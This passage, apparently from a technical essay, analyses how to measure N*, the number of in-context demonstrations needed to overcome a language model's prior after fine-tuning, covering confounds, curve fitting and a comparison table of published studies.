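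An instruction above the demonstrations also changes N*. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analyse a Bayesian learner whose error shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, at a rate set by the demonstrations. The task prior and any fixed instruction affect only a constant multiplier on that error. An instruction that made the ordinary task 20 times as probable would therefore change N* by the same amount as fine-tuning that did so. It would lower the log-odds by 3 and, in the α = 0.5 example, raise N* from 9 to 36. Krishna Kumar's flipped prompts began with an instruction of this kind, so the crossovers in that study partly reflect the instruction.

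The theory also supports keeping the instruction's wording constant. Repeating one unfamiliar instruction beside every demonstration adds a fixed penalty overall, but a different unfamiliar wording each time can add a new penalty with every demonstration, which would change the slope as well as the starting point. These results assume that the demonstrations distinguish the target task from every alternative, and a real model may not behave like the idealized learner.

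Formatting failures can make a score cross a threshold more than once as demonstrations are added. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored an F1 of 0.525 on a four-class task with no demonstrations (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false labels). Its score rose sharply with one demonstration, then fell to 0.553 with eight, when the model again produced badly formatted answers. Someone who tested only zero and eight demonstrations would think the model had learned almost nothing. Comparing the probabilities of the valid labels, instead of scoring the written answers, avoids much of this problem.

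In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat format reversed the pattern Liu had found with plain prompts, so a tuned model's N* may depend on the format as well as the tuning.

A model's bias towards one label can change N* even within one flipped task. Suppose a model favours the word "positive" by 2 nats, whatever the review. This makes the flipped label more likely on bad reviews and less likely on good ones. With b = −3, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, N* is 1 for bad reviews and 25 for good ones. Without the bias, it would be 9 for both. Reporting the two classes separately would reveal this difference.

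Averaging over prompts can also hide large differences between them. Suppose 60% of queries switch suddenly after 5 demonstrations and 40% after 100. The average curve passes 0.5 at 5 demonstrations. If the percentages are reversed, it passes 0.5 at 100, so a modest change in the mix raises N* twentyfold. The average also rises gradually even when every switch is abrupt, so the fitted slope will be too shallow. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their model describes averages over prompts better than it describes the raw data.

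### Curves that never cross

Some curves have no crossover. *MatheMagic* (2025) gave models up to 512 examples of altered mathematical tasks and asked them to work out the changed rule from the examples alone. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 17.4% with no examples and 19.4% with either eight or 64. Llama3 8B reached 32.7%, then dropped sharply after 128 examples. GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano improved steadily until about 32 examples and then levelled off.

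For the small Qwen model, N* is above 512, but this bound doesn't measure entrenchment because the model barely learned from the examples. A lower bound on N* is informative about the prior only if the curve is still rising, or if the same model learns a comparable task where it has no prior to overcome.

Leaving these cases out is worse, because it removes the most resistant models or prompts. Suppose three fine-tuning runs produce one model that crosses at 20 demonstrations, one that crosses at 40 and one that hasn't crossed by 128. The average of the two known crossovers is 30, but the average of all three must be above 62. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* may have a similar problem with its "flip threshold", the average minimum number of documents needed to change a model's answer. In its general setting, between 10.4% and 21.5% of answers changed, depending on the model.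 If the average covers only those answers, it leaves out the large majority that didn't change.

A curve that barely crosses 50% is also hard to interpret. Interpolating linearly between the SST-2 scores in Krishna Kumar puts the crossover at about 6 demonstrations for the base LLaMA-3.1-8B and 7.5 for its instruct version. The instruct model's final score was close to chance, so we would need to see its curve continue well above 50% before treating 7.5 as a real crossover and the difference as a sign that tuning made the flip slightly harder.

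A lower ceiling on the label's probability can also hide a crossover between tasks. If the demonstrated task gives its own label a probability of only 0.5, the label's probability can never pass 0.5. An experimenter who defines N* by the label would then report no crossover, even though the demonstrations had overcome the prior over tasks.

### What a sound measurement needs

To find out how entrenchment depends on fine-tuning, researchers should start with one base model and save copies before fine-tuning and at several points during it. They should repeat the training with different random seeds, since one run may be unusual. They should give every copy the same demonstrations in the same orders and format, with no instruction naming the ordinary task. They should lengthen the prompts until the curve has clearly flattened or the context window is nearly full.

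The fit then has to keep the offset, slope and ceiling separate. One way is to extend the formula used for steering:

p(N) = L + (C − L) × σ(b + γN^(1−α))

Here σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds into a probability, C is the ceiling, and L is the label's probability when the model is certain of the ordinary task. The steering model in effect sets L to 0 and C to 1, so fitting it to a language model with a low ceiling would distort its other terms. Fitting all five terms requires plenty of data on both sides of the crossover. Data from only a narrow range around the crossover might determine the ratio of b to γ but not their individual values.

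A control with no prior to overcome, like the one Wang and colleagues used, can help estimate the slope. The natural control for flipped labels is prompts with arbitrary labels. If tuning raises N* for flipped labels but doesn't change learning with arbitrary labels, a stronger prior is the more likely explanation.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) offers a simpler alternative to N*. It fine-tuned models on prompts with different numbers of demonstrations, keeping the number of training examples fixed. It then measured the gap between performance when the demonstrations followed the correct rule and performance when they followed a consistent but incorrect one. This gap can be measured even when a curve never crosses. But it reflects how much the model depends on its demonstrations, which could change because of either the prior or the evidence. The paper also left out prompts with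 no demonstrations, because its models had never trained on any, so the results can't show where the curve starts.

Published studies have done most parts of a sound measurement, but separately:

| Study | Amounts of fine-tuning | Learning curve over demonstrations | Terms fitted | N* reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, artificial sequences | Seven each for SFT and DPO | Yes | Prior, efficiency and ceiling | No |
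| Arora and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Base and Instruct only | Yes | Prior, efficiency and ceiling | No |
| Bigelow and colleagues | None (steering instead) | Yes, up to 128 | Offset and slope, no ceiling | Yes |
| Kossen and colleagues, Falcon | Base and instruct only | Yes | None | No |
| *New News* | Several points in training | No | None | No |

No published study appears to plot N* against the amount of fine-tuning. Arora and colleagues come closest, because their fitted terms are enough to calculate it at every dose. I would expect N* to jump at the dose where the prior abruptly shifts to the favoured process, then keep rising as heavier tuning lowers P₊ for the other processes, even if the prior has stopped moving. With the odds fixed at 99 to 1, K at 1 and P₋ at 0.2, lowering P₊ from 0.8 to 0.3 raises N* from 3.3 to 11.3, and lowering it to 0.22 raises N* to 48. At 0.2, the demonstrations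 no longer favour either task, and N* is infinite. This later rise would look like growing entrenchment, but it would come from the model forgetting how to do the other tasks.
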